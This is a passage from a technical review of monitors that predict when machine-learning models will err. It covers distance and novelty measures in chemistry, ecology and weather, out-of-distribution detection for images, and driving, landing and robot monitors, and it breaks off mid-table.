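The weakest of the positive results comes from ecology. *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (Young, Van Nuland and colleagues, 2026) predicted the number of species of certain soil fungi from satellite images, using about 12,000 soil samples from Europe and Asia. The 10% of samples with the largest errors were farther from the training data, by 0.83 standard deviations in the satellite features. They were also more isolated, with an average of 8 other samples within a kilometre, compared with 87 for the rest.

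Despite those differences, flagging samples by distance catches little of the error. The most distant tenth of the samples accounted for 16.5% of all error, and the most isolated tenth for 16.7%. A perfect monitor would flag the tenth with the largest errors, which accounted for 39.7%. Rejecting the most distant tenth would leave samples with an average error about 7% lower than that of the full set, compared with 33% lower if the tenth with the largest errors were rejected.

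The same model and distance measure can produce results in both groups. This happens with the force fields for force and energy, and with the weather model for temperature and humidity. The predicted property and the choice of distance measure therefore seem to matter more than the field of science. How researchers test the relationship between error and distance also matters.

### Averages and single inputs

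Distance can predict the average error of a large group and still rank single inputs poorly. Suppose that an input's error is a + b·d plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and that the distances have standard deviation s. The correlation between distance and error is then

r = b·s / √(b²s² + σ²)

If a researcher averages the errors of n inputs at about the same distance, the noise shrinks and the correlation becomes

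rₙ = b·s / √(b²s² + σ²/n)

With r = 0.4, distance accounts for 16% of the variation in errors on single inputs. For groups of 100 inputs, the second formula gives a correlation of 0.97, so distance accounts for 95% of the variation in the average errors. A plot of the group averages would show a nearly perfect correlation, although the monitor would still often misjudge single inputs.

Each point behind the weather model's R² of 0.90 is a typical error over a month of hourly maps, so the R² doesn't show which hours or districts the model gets wrong. Comparisons between whole test sets have a similar limit. The fungus model's R² fell from 0.54 in a random split to about 0.30 when the test samples lay roughly 2 kilometres from the training samples. In *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, Tiwari, Mądra-Gackowska and colleagues (2026) predicted which compounds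 pass from the blood into the brain. Their model's AUROC was 0.948 on ordinary test compounds and 0.914 on 175 structurally distinct ones. Both drops suggest that distance matters, but neither would help a user decide whether to trust the prediction for one soil sample or one drug.

Du and colleagues report that, for single structures, distance had a rank correlation of 0.34 to 0.50 with force error and 0.31 to 0.42 with stress error. If distance and error follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, the force correlations imply that the more distant of two random structures has the larger force error 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

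Some of the remaining scatter is systematic. Du and colleagues compared atoms that were closer together than usual with atoms that were farther apart than usual by the same amount, for the same pairs of elements. Force errors were 1.81 to 1.95 times as large for the closer atoms. The distance from the usual spacing is the same in both cases, so it can't account for this difference.

A measure that ignores the training data also predicted error well. Du and colleagues ordered the structures by how tightly their closest atoms are packed, relative to the atoms' normal sizes. The median force error rose from about 60 millielectronvolts per ångström in the lowest tenth to about 240 in the highest. This fourfold rise is not directly comparable with the rise across quarters by distance, because tenths are more extreme groups. But it suggests that some structures are hard for these models whether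 or not they are unfamiliar. Du and colleagues also measured how unevenly each atom's neighbours are spaced and compared the results with the largest training set. In this respect, the structures with the largest force errors were more familiar, with an overlap of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for those with the smallest errors.

### Test sets with a narrow range of distances

The formula for r also gives a lower correlation when all the test inputs are about equally far from the training data. If b and σ both equal 1, the correlation is 0.71 when the distances have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.20 when the standard deviation is 0.2. Each unit of distance adds the same amount of error in both cases.

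Zhu and Liu explain their flat result this way. To make the test fair, they had grouped similar compounds into clusters and kept each cluster together when they split the data. This removed the compounds most similar to each test compound from its training set, and the median similarity to the five nearest training compounds was about 0.45. The test therefore had few easy cases near the training data, and it also had few remote ones. Among the 20,793 PFAS outside the study, only 26% have a similarity of 0.4 or more, and most are less similar to the training data than any compound in the test, so a user can learn very little about them from the flat trend.

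The groups were also small, at about 52 compounds each. When Zhu and Liu split the same compounds into five parts for testing, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across the parts. A real decline of several hundredths between the similarity groups could easily go unnoticed.

They widened the range by holding out whole chemical subfamilies. The average AUROC over seven subfamilies fell only from 0.717 to 0.699, and it rose for four of them. AUROC for the largest, a mixed group of 93 compounds, fell from 0.710 to 0.588, but holding that group out also removed almost half of the training data. For one small subfamily, the sulfonamides, the model did worse than chance both when it had seen relatives (0.427) and when it had not (0.412), so a monitor would be right to reject them, but for a reason other than distance.

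A very wide range of distances can mislead in the opposite direction. The distances in the weather study run from about 0.1 to 11, and the farthest months account for much of the high R². The line is less accurate at short distances. At a distance of 0.11, it predicts an error of 1.2 K, but the model that Marey and colleagues tested was off by 2.8 K. Someone choosing between the model and plain interpolation needs the relationship to hold at distances around 0.8, and an R² computed over the whole range doesn't show that it does.

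### Circular evaluations

An evaluation is circular if it uses the errors to help decide which inputs count as distant. QSAR developers often plot each compound's leverage against its error, in a chart called a Williams plot, and draw a limit on each axis. If they count a compound as outside the domain when it crosses either limit, the compounds outside will tend to have larger errors, because some were classified as outside for having large errors.

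The effect can be large. Tiwari and colleagues also built a model of how strongly a compound concentrates in the brain, with a typical error of 0.47 log units on 212 test compounds. A developer defining the domain of a model with these results might flag 10 compounds for high leverage and another five for large errors. If the first 10 have errors no larger than usual and the other five are each off by 1.5 log units, the typical error is 0.93 among the 15 flagged compounds and 0.42 among the other 197. The domain then seems to separate bad predictions from good ones, although leverage contributed nothing. The developer also couldn't apply the error limit to a new compound, because its true value is unknown.

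The work-function study contains a milder case. Meng and colleagues chose their cutoff of 0.97 by looking at the curve of error against distance, then reported how often the cutoff agreed with the true status of the surfaces. Both classed 84% of surfaces as inside and 9.4% as outside. (They give the total as 95.4%, but the two parts add up to 93.4%.) But in the method they follow, a surface's true status depends on the typical error of a group of surfaces with similar scores. If the group errors rise steadily with the score, some cutoff will match the true status of every surface, however much individual errors vary within each group. The agreement therefore confirms that the curve rises, which the plot already showed, but doesn't measure how well the score identifies individual bad predictions.

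The usual remedy is to test the relationship on inputs that were not used to fit it. Marey and colleagues refitted their line eight times, leaving out a different month each time, and predicted the errors for the month left out. The R² fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. They had compared definitions of distance on the same eight months, but the one they kept did not score highest, so that choice probably did little to inflate the result. The predictions were less reliable at the cold extreme. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the errors contained 78% of those for January and 95% of those for the other months.

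### Conditions under which distance has predicted error

The evidence suggests six conditions, stated here as claims a developer could test on another model. At most a few studies support each one.

- **Neighbours have informative answers.** If copying the answer of the nearest training example predicts new inputs no better than guessing the average, error won't rise steadily with distance. Conductivity fits this claim, as does Sheridan and colleagues' finding that the trend is stronger where similar molecules have similar activities. Viscosity may be an exception.
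- **The distance contains what drives the output in question.** A distance that works for one output will fail for another that depends on different variables, and adding those variables will improve it. This happened for wind. Nobody has yet found the variables that would do it for humidity.
- **The test covers the distances that occur in use.** A flat trend over a narrow range will turn into a rising one when the test includes more remote inputs. For PFAS this is still open, because the remote compounds have no measured answers.
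- **Other causes of error are small, or the user needs only averages.** The correlation between distance and error will be higher for groups than for single inputs, and it will increase with the size of the group. Where some inputs are much harder than others at the same distance, as with closely packed atoms, ranking single inputs will remain difficult.
- **The relationship survives on new data.** A distance and cutoff chosen on one set of inputs will separate large errors from small ones on another set that played no part in the choice.
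- **Moving the training data moves the error.** New training data will reduce the error on a distant input only if they bring the training set closer to it. Marey and colleagues tested this directly by withholding both Januaries while they increased the training data from four months to six. The distance to January stayed near or above 4, and the error there stayed between 11.5 and 13.2 K.

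## An unusual input is not always a wrong answer

The measurements so far compare distance with error. In image recognition, researchers more often test a monitor on another task, which is to separate images that come from the training source from images that don't. They hope that a monitor that does this well will also catch the model's mistakes. That hope runs together three questions about an input:

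- Did it come from a different source than the training data?
- Is it rare?
- Will the model get it wrong?

Suppose a driving model learned from footage of sunny roads. A snowy road is an out-of-distribution input. A horse on a sunny road is rare but still in-distribution, because anyone who kept filming sunny roads would eventually record one. Out-of-distribution inputs can also be common, since most roads may be snowy in winter. The model may handle both the snow and the horse correctly, but drive off the road at an ordinary bend in full sun.

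Suppose a model receives 900 familiar inputs and 100 novel ones, and a novelty detector rejects exactly the novel ones.

| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, accepted | 45 | 855 |
| Novel, rejected | 30 | 70 |

The detector removes 30 of the 75 errors and misses the other 45, and it also discards 70 right answers. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 7.5% to 5%. The detector's AUROC for novelty is already 1, so a better novelty detector wouldn't help. Its AUROC for errors is only 0.66, even though the model fails six times as often on novel inputs as on familiar ones. If the developers then retrain the model and it makes only five errors on the novel inputs, the detector's AUROC for errors drops to 0.5, while its AUROC for novelty stays at 1.

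A monitor that flagged exactly the 75 errors would be ideal for the user. It would score poorly as a novelty detector, though, because it would miss 70 of the 100 novel inputs, and 45 of its 75 alarms would be for familiar inputs.

### Perfect detection of foreign images

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much detecting foreign inputs differs from detecting wrong answers on real images. They argue that a monitor's job is to reject wrong answers, and that people adopted detecting foreign inputs as a stand-in. They used three standard collections of small pictures: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine foreign sets. Three contained kinds of object that the model had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated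 copies of the test images, and three contained copies altered to fool the model. They tested two networks for each collection, for a total of 54 scenarios.

One experiment simulated a perfect detector of foreign images by using the known source of each image. On new kinds of object, the model had no correct label to give, so the detector discarded only wrong answers. It still missed the errors on familiar images, and the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. On altered images, it caught a smaller share and also discarded many right answers.

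Even a figure like 93% depends on the share of foreign images in the test. One of their networks was wrong on 6.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If half of all images are foreign, a perfect detector of foreign images catches 94% of that network's errors. If only one in 100 is foreign, it catches 14%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images.

The brightened images show that a detector's usefulness also depends on the model. The same network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when the researchers doubled the brightness and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. In a set of 100 ordinary images and 100 at double brightness, a perfect detector of brightened images would catch 76% of the network's errors but discard 80 right answers. At quadruple brightness, it would catch 91% of the errors and discard 38 right answers. Guérin and colleagues also see no objective way to decide how bright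 an image must be to count as foreign. They cite work showing that even ordinary test images almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training images.

Next they compared six real monitors, all of which read the network's features or outputs. They tested the monitors in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once on detecting foreign images and once on detecting errors, and the two sets of results differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an image only if its features fall within boxes drawn around the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such clear lead in catching foreign images. The choice of task can therefore change which monitor looks best, though the study doesn't count how often the best detector of foreign images failed to be the best detector of errors.

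Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong. One network got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and a monitor that treats those images as examples of safe inputs will accept others like them. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision. The gain is small, but the change takes little effort, and the developer of an external monitor can make it for a closed model by running that model on the training images.

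### The 2025 critique and how far it reaches

Guérin and colleagues think that detecting foreign inputs is the wrong aim. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular methods don't achieve even that aim, because they rely on a classifier that learned only to tell familiar categories apart.

Many of these methods measure how far a new image's features (the classifier's internal description of the image) are from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A distance measure based on those features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing.

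Other methods use the classifier's uncertainty about which label to give. These methods can miss unusual inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks with the same high confidence it had for real trucks. They can also flag ordinary inputs, because a photograph from the training source that shows several objects leaves a classifier unsure which one to name.

Much of this doesn't apply to an input-only monitor. The overlap between cats and dogs arises in features that the classifier learned for its own task, and a monitor with its own description of the images can tell cats from dogs. The point about uncertainty does apply to external monitors that read the classifier's probabilities, but how much it matters depends on the monitor's purpose. Flagging the photograph with several objects is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect foreign images, but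 reasonable if it is meant to detect errors. The dogs labelled as trucks are a failure for both purposes.

Monitors that rely on disagreement between models face a related objection. Models agree more as their training data grow, and Li and colleagues point out that this can happen on foreign inputs too. With unlimited familiar data, the disagreement would vanish even though foreign inputs would still exist. This argument concerns the limit of unlimited data, so it is compatible with the good results that Tetko and colleagues got from model disagreement using 644 molecules.

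The problem of choosing a distance arises here too. Image features vary along many directions, and only some of them separate familiar images from a particular foreign set. When Li and colleagues used the foreign images to choose the most useful directions and kept only those, the AUROC of a standard feature distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network they examined closely, the directions that worked best for one foreign set made detection worse on others. A monitor's developer usually doesn't know which foreign inputs will turn up, so choosing the directions is partly a guess.

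Using a large general-purpose network to describe the images does not fully avoid the problem. The largest one that Li and colleagues tried, a version of DINOv2, was trained on internet-scale image data. They tested it on photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Even a simple classifier that took DINOv2's features as input and was trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 0.95. Detection methods that were not trained on both did worse.

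### Why a density model can prefer foreign images

The density score of Schultz and colleagues uses a simple estimate of p(x), the density of the training data at x. Later density models are neural networks trained on raw pixels, and flagging images to which they assign a low p(x) can miss foreign ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher p(x) to SVHN's images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

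A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers, enough for 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. In the training images, each number varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the density is then

log p(x) = constant − ½(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₃₀₇₂²)

For a typical training image, the squares add up to about 3,072. Foreign images with the same average but half the standard deviation have less contrast, and their squares add up to about 768. Their log density is therefore higher by ½(3,072 − 768) = 1,152, and they lie nearer the peak of the density than any training image. The training images lie farther out because the region near the peak has so little volume in 3,072 dimensions.

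Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that their models captured low-level statistics of the images rather than what the images show. Li and colleagues think the trouble is more basic, because p(x) is the wrong quantity. The odds that an input is foreign are

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar) × constant

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Their example has familiar inputs spread normally around 0 and foreign inputs spread normally around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density for the familiar inputs ranks an input as riskier the farther it is from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC works out at 0.86. A badly wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks inputs simply by how large they are and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the foreign inputs happen to lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08.

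Density also depends on how the input is represented. Suppose a brightness x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is the same everywhere. If a camera records y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y). A dark pixel with x = 0.1 then has density 5 and a bright one with x = 0.9 has density 0.56, although only the scale has changed. The ratio in the formula above would stay the same.

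Rare inputs also cause problems for a monitor. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the images show dogs, each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that captures the frequency of every breed rates nearly every dog as more suspicious than any cat. A monitor meant to detect other animals would do better if it recorded only "dog" or "cat", but choosing which details to leave out requires some idea of what will count as foreign.

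One of several repairs researchers have tried is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the sum of squares for training images stays close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The low-contrast images are 29 standard deviations away, so they are easy to detect. Li and colleagues reply that the result depends on which quantity the test checks. An image whose numbers all equal 1 has an ordinary sum of squares, but its average is 55 standard deviations from its expected value.

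They also cite proposals to compare the density with that of a second model, to correct it for how simple the image is, and to use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. They tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Its loss (a measure of how well it removes noise from an image) detected photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model could often rebuild a noisy texture accurately without having trained on any. A better density model also does not reliably make a better monitor. Among models trained on photographs of faces, those that fitted the faces best were worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images than some that fitted the faces less well.

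### SelfOracle, a working case in driving

An input-only monitor can still be useful where unusual conditions cause most of the failures. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduces such a monitor, SelfOracle, for models that steer a simulated car from camera images. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder trained on images from normal, sunny driving. While the car drives, SelfOracle computes the average squared difference between each camera image and the autoencoder's rebuilt version, smooths this error over several frames, and raises an alarm when the smoothed error passes a limit.

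The researchers ran 72 simulations with three driving models on three tracks, adding darkness, rain, snow and fog in most of them. SelfOracle was meant to raise an alarm several seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the best kind of autoencoder and the looser of two alarm limits, it caught 405 of 526 failures, or 77%, and its AUROC was 0.92. The false alarm rate in normal driving at that limit was 4.6% according to the detailed results, although the paper's introduction lists 1% alongside the 77%. At the stricter limit, SelfOracle caught 56% of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 0.2%.

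In unusual weather, only 28% of the alarms at the looser limit came before a failure. The other 1,027 sounded when the images looked strange but no failure was about to happen, which is a novelty detector's typical mistake. The test also favors the monitor, because the driving models had trained only on sunny roads and the simulator kept changing the light and weather. The researchers caution that the long warning times may partly reflect this design.

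SelfOracle did much better than a nearest-neighbour monitor, the researchers' own version of a method called DeepRoad, which caught 33% of the failures with about as many false alarms as SelfOracle. The nearest-neighbour monitor extracts features from each image with a network trained on ImageNet, reduces them to three numbers, and averages the distances to the 500 nearest of 3,000 training images. Both monitors look for unfamiliar images, so the difference comes from how they represent and compare them.

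A later study, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), tested several monitors on 265 failures, grouped by cause: extreme weather, moderate weather, and a faulty driving model in sunny weather. The table gives each monitor's F3 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed failures more heavily than false alarms. The ThirdEye monitor reads which parts of the image the driving model attends to.

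| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty model, sunny weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 |
| Disagreement among 10 networks | 87 | 93 | 95 |
| Disagreement among 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 |

SelfOracle did worst on failures caused by the model itself, as expected of a monitor that detects only unusual images. It still caught 57% of them on average, perhaps because a car's camera starts to capture unusual views as the car drifts towards the edge of the road. The timing fits this explanation, since it caught 82% of these failures one second ahead and 41% three seconds ahead.

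Grewal and colleagues call disagreement a white-box method, meaning that it needs access to the driving model's internals. In their test, however, newly trained networks scored images recorded while other models were driving. This made disagreement an input-only monitor, like the 100 networks of Tetko and colleagues. It again did better than most of the alternatives. The networks had learned to steer from labelled images, while SelfOracle's autoencoder had learned only what sunny roads look like.

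More recent work on driving also finds that a monitor can do well without the model's internals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) predicted a route planner's failures with an AUROC of 0.92 from the car's motion, driving command and planned path, compared with 0.87 from the planner's internal features. Unlike SelfOracle, the monitor that scored 0.92 has access to the model's answer, the planned path. Giving a monitor a list of known failure types can also reduce false alarms. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a list of failure types found in earlier driving helped a model that interprets both video and text distinguish unsafe scenes from rare but harmless ones.

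### Three monitors for one landing

If unusual conditions and model errors are different things, a system can have a separate monitor for each. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tried this on a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. Their three monitors run one after another:

- The operating-conditions monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the range that the designers specified, using data from other sensors.
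- The foreign-input monitor checks four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects values at the extremes of the training data.
- The model-error monitor checks whether the network's late features resemble those behind its correct training detections. It reads internals, so it is not external.

This order saves work because the network never processes an image that an input check has rejected. The operating-conditions monitor also consists of plain rules that engineers can verify and certify. Even when it doesn't catch errors, it keeps the system from being used in conditions it wasn't designed for.

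The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the training data, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. In the table, the two middle columns show shares of all images, and the last column shows the error rate among accepted images, calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
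| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Foreign inputs | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch nearly half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their separate gains nearly add up. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch 41% of the errors. The gains from three random monitors with the same rejection rates would nearly add up too. On these images, the two input checks are hardly better than chance at finding errors. The model-error monitor is the most selective of the three, since the model is wrong on 38% of the images that this monitor rejects.

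The foreign-input monitor was more useful when Dario and colleagues damaged the images with glare, blur, fog or noise. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The foreign-input monitor rejected practically all of them, while the model-error monitor caught about one error in 17. Under light noise, the network was still right on 68% of images, but the foreign-input monitor again rejected nearly everything. Dario and colleagues accept losing these right answers because such damage is rare in practice, but they consider the loss of right answers on ordinary images too high for a safety-critical system.

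The four properties the monitor uses also determine which kinds of damage it can detect. A medium-strength frosted-glass effect raised the network's error rate to 39% but hardly changed those properties. The monitor rejected 19% of the frosted images, the same share as for undamaged ones.

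## What the model's outputs and internals add

An input-only monitor gives an input the same score whatever the model answers. Monitors that also use the model's outputs or internals have more information, but published results are hard to compare because they usually come from different models, inputs and definitions of failure. A few researchers have kept all of these fixed and changed only the information available to the monitor.

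### Distance against class probability

Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, made this comparison in chemistry. They trained six kinds of classifier on ten public data sets, each with two classes, such as molecules that do and don't cause mutations. They scored every prediction with two groups of measures. Novelty measures use only the molecules' descriptors; one example is the average distance to the five nearest training molecules. Confidence measures use the trained classifier. The simplest is the class probability, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. An external monitor can use this number if a closed model returns it with its answer.

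For each classifier, Klingspohn and colleagues ranked the measures on every data set and averaged the ranks. No novelty measure ranked above a confidence measure for any of the six classifiers. The class probability did significantly better than chance on nine or all ten data sets, depending on the classifier. The best novelty measure overall, based on the angle between descriptor lists, did so on four to seven, and the distances based on Tanimoto similarity did so on at most two.

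Their explanation is based on the decision boundary, the line where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. Suppose a classifier calls a molecule toxic when some descriptor is above 5. The training molecules have values from 0 to 10, and near 5 about half of them are toxic. A new molecule with a value of 14 is far from the training data but also far from the boundary, so the classifier is probably right to call it toxic. A molecule with a value of 5.1 is close to many training molecules, but the classifier's answer is little better than chance. A novelty measure rejects the molecule at 14 and accepts the one at 5.1, while the class probability does the reverse. If toxicity disappeared above 12, however, the classifier would be confidently wrong about the molecule at 14, and only the novelty measure would give a warning.

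A nearest-neighbour classifier's class probability is the share of a molecule's nearest training compounds that have the predicted label. A novelty measure based on distance uses the same compounds but ignores their labels. On the mutation data, the class probability scored 0.82 for this classifier and the average distance scored 0.77. Anyone with the labelled training data could also count the neighbours' labels, without access to the model.

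These scores are AUROCs, but they don't measure how well a monitor ranks failures. Klingspohn and colleagues put the molecules in order from the most reliable "yes" to the most reliable "no" and measured how well that order separates the true yeses from the true noes. A good classifier gets a high figure even if the reliability score is random. If Se is the share of true yeses that the classifier gets right, and Sp the share of true noes, then the limits are

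random reliability score: (Se + Sp)/2

perfect reliability score: 1 − (1 − Se)(1 − Sp)

A random forest on the mutation data had a sensitivity of 0.823 and a specificity of 0.770, so the limits were 0.797 and 0.959. The class probability scored 0.87, and the best novelty measure scored 0.81.

One can convert these figures into something closer to the usual AUROC for failures. Take one right and one wrong prediction of the same class, and let A be the chance that the monitor rates the wrong one as riskier. Averaged over the two classes, A satisfies

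published AUROC = Se·Sp + A·[Se(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)Sp]

which gives about 0.73 for the class probability and 0.54 for the novelty measure. The published gap of 0.06 is therefore a gap of about 0.19 in the ability to pick out errors. On an easier data set, where the forest was right about 95% of the time, a random score already reaches 0.954 and a perfect one 0.998, so the published figures leave almost no room for a difference to show.

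Klingspohn and colleagues split most of the data sets at random, which usually leaves close relatives of the test molecules in the training set, so a novelty measure has few novel molecules to find. The study is therefore strong evidence that distance is a poor way to find errors among familiar molecules, but much weaker evidence about molecules from a new chemical family. They still consider novelty measures useful for detecting when a user has moved on to unfamiliar kinds of molecules.

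Class probabilities are less informative when a classifier has learned little about the answers, because it has also learned little about which of its answers are right. On a liver toxicity data set where the forest predicted poorly, its class probability scored 0.59, and the novelty measures scored between 0.54 and 0.58.

A model that predicts a quantity, such as a half-life, also gives no class probability, so chemists usually use the spread among several models' predictions instead. This spread did well in Tetko and colleagues' tests, but Klingspohn and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than the class probability on yes-or-no tasks.

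### Agreement with other classifiers

A monitor can combine all of these signals. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SPROUT, which works with any classifier that returns class probabilities. It uses nine kinds of measure. Some describe how unusual the input is, for example by counting the features outside their normal range or by running an autoencoder. Others use the classifier's probabilities, and several compare the classifier's answer with those of other classifiers trained on the same task. A second program then uses all the scores to accept or reject the answer.

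Khokhar and colleagues trained this second program on errors from some data sets and tested it on others. A developer therefore has to set up the measures for a new task but can reuse the program that weighs them. The researchers built separate versions of the program for tables with labelled training data, tables without labels, and images. The table below shows the total weight each version gave to each kind of evidence, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

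| Evidence | Tables, with labels | Tables, without labels | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other classifiers | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| The classifier's own probabilities | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| How unusual the input is | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Other measures | 0.01 | 0.03 | – |

These weights describe how the trained program uses the scores. They don't show how much worse the program would do without a given score, because the weight is divided among scores that measure overlapping things.

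The study used 35 data sets but does not report the overall share of errors that SPROUT rejected, and the results vary widely. A logistic regression that classifies network attacks was wrong on 22.63% of its inputs. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the inputs, including every error, so it discarded almost no correct answers. A network that recognises food was wrong on 16.7% of photographs, and SPROUT rejected 80% of those errors, which left accepted wrong answers on 3.3% of photographs. But it rejected only a small share of the errors on photographs of flowers and on faces with different expressions.

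The perfect result may be due in large part to the comparison classifiers. One of them uses boosted decision trees, which usually do very well on tabular data, while logistic regression is a much simpler method. If a strong classifier is nearly always right, it will disagree with a weak one on nearly all of the weak one's errors, but the user could then just use the strong classifier's answer. SPROUT is more useful when the monitored classifier is at least as good as the ones it is compared with. The monitored system, which has to run the extra classifiers, also took four to five times as long per prediction as the classifier alone.

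### Why internals might add nothing

A model's activations are computed from its input and its weights. If the weights are fixed, the same input always produces the same activations h(x), so

P(wrong | x, h(x)) = P(wrong | x)

An ideal monitor that saw the whole input and had unlimited records of the model's errors would gain nothing from reading the model's activations. When a language model picks its words partly at random, the monitor would also need to see the words produced so far for this to hold.

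Real monitors have limited records and often see only a summary of the input. Activations can still help them because they encode the relevant features in a form that is easier to learn from. Whether internals help in practice therefore depends on what the monitor already has. A monitor that does well using activations may only be recovering information that the outputs also show.

### Lane maps and planned routes

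Advani tested for this directly by adding internals to a monitor that already had good outside evidence. One of the two driving models maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the average error in lane shape exceeded half a metre. The other plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and a plan counted as a failure if it differed from a human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average.

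The outside monitor for lane maps used 167 numbers computed from the finished map, such as lane length and curvature, the model's confidence in the lanes, and signs that the model had drawn the same lane twice. The outside monitor for planning used the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command. All the monitors in the table were trained on labelled failures, and the figures are AUROCs.

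| What the monitor sees | Bad lane map | Path far from the human's | Path touches the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Outside evidence | 0.825 | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.802 |

Adding internals did not produce a clear gain anywhere. For lane maps, the AUROC fell by 0.014 in the main test and rose by 0.006 on average over five training runs. Both 95% intervals included zero, and the higher upper bound was 0.027, so a small benefit remains possible. Combining the two monitors' final scores instead of their raw inputs also made almost no difference. When the user rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest fell from 32.86% to 32.78%.

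The planning result could be circular, because failure is defined partly by the planned path, which the outside monitor sees. The last column helps address this concern. There, a plan fails if it takes the car over the edge of the road where the human driver stayed clear of it. The outside monitor has no map of the road, but it still did better than the internals. When failure meant passing within a metre of another road user, both scored about 0.70.

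The result also depends on how good the outside monitor is. When failure meant either a large deviation from the human's path or a new collision, a monitor using the car's motion and the command scored an AUROC of 0.753. Using the planned path and the command gave 0.815, using the internals gave 0.844, and using all the outside evidence together gave 0.900. A researcher who had compared the internals only with either of the first two monitors would have concluded that a monitor needs the internals.

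A monitor can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard situations rather than failures. Outside evidence predicted errors in the car's final heading with an AUROC of 0.92, but the driving command alone reached 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance, so such a monitor can warn a driver to be careful in turns but can't predict which turn the model will get wrong.

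Novelty was still a weak signal when measured from the model's internals. For lane maps, the best measure of activation novelty had an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.780 after training on failures. For planning, the AUROC was 0.500 for the novelty of the image features and 0.526 for the novelty of a bird's-eye view of the scene.

### Robots in unfamiliar settings

The driving models were tested on data much like their training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, also tried a monitor for robots on models and settings it had not learned from. The robots use models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor follows three quantities over a short window of time:

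- how varied the robot's actions are
- how well each action predicts the next
- how closely the actions are tied to changes in what the robot senses

Each kind of failure has its own pattern. A robot's actions become much less varied when it freezes and much more varied when it drifts away from its goal. When it moves as if holding an object it failed to grasp, its actions are no longer connected to what it senses.

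The standard version computes these quantities from the model's internals. Yang and colleagues then replaced the internal description of the action with the movement the robot made, and the internal description of the scene with the robot's measured joint positions and similar readings. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the monitor's accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing would score 0.5. The middle column shows results for a monitor trained on one robot model and used on another in the same simulated tasks. The last column shows results for a monitor trained in simulation and used on a real robot with a different model.

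| Action and scene as described by | Familiar setting | New model | Real robot |
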